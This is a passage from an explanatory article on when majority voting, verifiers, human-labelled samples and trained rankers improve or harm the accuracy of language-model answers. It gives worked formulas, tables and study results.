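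The calls on each question form a pair. If pairs with exactly one correct answer are more than twice as common as pairs with both wrong, a vote of three is guaranteed to be more accurate on average than a single call. Let D be the share of pairs with exactly one correct, W the share with both wrong, and R the share with both right. The bounds on the gain from three votes are then

smallest gain = (D/2) × (D/2 − W) / (D/2 + W)

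largest gain = (D/2) × (R − D/2) / (R + D/2)

Each row below is a possible result for 100 pairs, treated as if it gave the exact shares for the task.

| Both right | Exactly one right | Both wrong | Accuracy of one call | Change with three votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 30 | 10 | 75% | +3.0 to +9.0 points |
| 70 | 10 | 20 | 75% | −3.0 to +4.3 points |
| 75 | 0 | 25 | 75% | None |
| 10 | 40 | 50 | 30% | −8.6 to −6.7 points |

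In the first row, 30 is more than twice 10, so voting must help. In the second row, single calls are just as accurate, but most errors repeat, so voting could help or hurt. In the last row, even the largest possible gain is negative, so voting must hurt.

The rule is easiest to understand in the worst case for voting, where the model always answers some questions correctly and has the same success rate b on all the others. On those others, two calls give exactly one right answer with probability 2b(1 − b) and two wrong answers with probability (1 − b)². The first probability is more than twice the second exactly when b is above one half, which is Condorcet's condition. In the worst case for the first row, the model is always right on 37.5% of the questions and right 60% of the time on the rest. A majority vote over three calls raises that 60% to 64.8%, so overall accuracy rises by 3.0 points.

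Real tests must allow for sampling error, and 100 pairs would usually be too few. Liu used 6,144 questions in each of two tests and found, with 95% confidence, that the gains were at least 0.70 and 0.72 points. When the models answered a subset of the questions a third time, the measured gains were 3.22 and 4.65 points. In another test, a Qwen model's two calls disagreed on only about 0.6% of 8,192 questions, which was enough to rule out a gain of more than half a point from three or five votes without more samples.

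The test assumes that the calls are conditionally independent and that the labelled questions resemble those the model will face. It does not correct any answer, and a task that passes can still include questions on which voting makes errors more likely. A large gain from voting also does not imply high accuracy. Raising a Llama model's temperature from 0.2 to 2 increased its five-vote gain from −0.06 to 2.57 points but made single calls less accurate. On school mathematics, where nine-call votes did help, two calls were not enough to establish whether the gain was positive.

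### Verifiers and their errors

A verifier provides evidence beyond the number of samples that agree. It may be a test suite for a program, a checker for a formal proof, or another model that grades the answer. Each can still accept a wrong answer. A test suite can miss a bug. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches the original question. A model used as a judge may accept errors it would make itself.

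Even a fairly good verifier can lower accuracy if the majority answer is already right on most questions. Suppose a vote is right on 80 of 100 questions, and a verifier corrects 30% of the wrong answers but also replaces 10% of the right ones with wrong ones. It corrects six answers and spoils eight, so the number of right answers falls to 78. If it spoiled only 5% of the right answers, the number would rise to 82.

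Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, counted both kinds of change on 150 competition mathematics questions. For each of three open reasoning models, they took a majority vote over 16 answers. They then obtained eight more answers from each of three sources: more reasoning by the same model, Python programs that the model wrote and a computer ran, and reasoning by one of the other models. If enough of the eight answers from a source agreed on a different answer, that answer replaced the majority's.

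The vote was right 78.4% of the time, and at least one of the 16 samples was correct 87.7% of the time. When the vote was wrong, the samples included the correct answer in only 43% of cases. Even perfect weights or a perfect judge, choosing among the same samples, could not have corrected the other 57%.

The next table gives results per 100 cases for two of the sources. A case is one model's vote on one question. The two spoiled counts for the more accurate model follow from the paper's accuracy figures.

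| Source of the eight extra answers | Agreement required | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs | 5 of 8 | 2.81 | 0.67 |
| Programs | 6 of 8 | 2.59 | 0 |
| Programs | 8 of 8 | 1.70 | 0 |
| A more accurate model | 5 of 8 | 9.04 | 0.45 |
| A more accurate model | 8 of 8 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

More reasoning by the same model raised accuracy by only 0.74 points when five of the eight new answers had to agree, and it changed no answers when seven had to. In 31% of the cases where the original vote was wrong, at least five of the eight new answers repeated the mistake. For programs, the figure was only 11%, which suggests that their errors are partly different from those of written reasoning.

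A smaller test suggests that running the programs matters. Running them raised gpt-oss-20b's accuracy by 3.3 points, while having the model predict what the same programs would print never changed a vote. But the gain came from only five questions. A program can also run without errors and still solve the wrong problem, and in 29% of the cases with a wrong vote, fewer than five of the eight programs produced a usable answer.

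A more accurate model corrected the most errors, but using that model alone would usually have been simpler. Letting Qwen3-30B override the weakest model raised accuracy from 69.6% to 83.6%, but a vote among the same eight Qwen answers, without the weaker model's 16, scored 84.0%. A less accurate helper lowered accuracy by 1.19 points when five of eight answers had to agree, although this difference could be due to chance.

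Requiring more agreement made changes rarer but not always more likely to correct an error. For the more accurate helpers, 84% of the changes corrected an error when seven of eight had to agree. When all eight had to agree, only 54% did, though that figure comes from just five questions. Ma and Zhang also tested a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, as a judge that chose among the five leading answers. It raised accuracy by 4.9 points on one set of questions and lowered it by 1.1 on another.

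### Correcting errors with human labels

People can check a small random sample of answers to measure how often the majority is wrong. Mouzouni suggests checking 50 to 100 answers, then dividing the number the majority got right by the number checked plus one. If the majority got 92 of 100 right, the result is 92/101, or 91.1%.

Mouzouni describes this figure as a guaranteed lower bound on future accuracy, but the guarantee holds only on average over possible samples, so the figure from any one sample can be higher than the true accuracy. With 92 of 100 right, the true accuracy could plausibly be from 85% to 96%. The check measures the error rate but does not change any answers.

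When the goal is a total or an average, labels can correct the estimate itself. *Prediction-powered inference* does this by adding the average error on a labelled sample to the model's estimate for the whole set:

corrected average = model's average on all items + average of (human label − model's answer) on the labelled items

Suppose a model classifies 30% of 10,000 customer messages as complaints. People then read 200 of the messages, chosen at random. The model had labeled 60 of these as complaints, but 20 of the 60 were not, and it had missed four real complaints. The average error is (4 − 20)/200, or −8 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 22%.

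The margin of error is about 4.8 points, compared with 5.7 from the 200 human labels alone. The improvement is modest because this model makes many mistakes. A more accurate model would reduce the margin further, but a very poor one can make the estimate less precise than the labels alone. If the model labeled a random 30% of messages as complaints, the margin would be over 8 points. The method requires a random sample of the items, and old labels may no longer work if the model or the messages change. It also does not identify which of the other 9,800 messages the model got wrong.

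One can correct individual answers by using labels to train a system that chooses among the samples. In *Boosting Self-Consistency with Ranking*, Marina, Moskovskiy and colleagues (2026) trained a small ranking model on questions with known answers. It scores each candidate using five features, including its length, its share of the votes and how close its meaning is to that of the other answers. On questions about obscure facts, the ranker did better with 18 samples from a Llama model than a plain vote did with 99. When both used 99 samples, the ranker was about two points more accurate.

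The ranker relies on the signs of a correct answer being the same in new questions as in its training data. Rankers trained on two sets of factual questions averaged only 50% and 52% on competition mathematics, compared with 60% for one trained on mathematics. The rankers trained on factual questions also did worse than a plain vote, which the published gains imply averaged about 57%.
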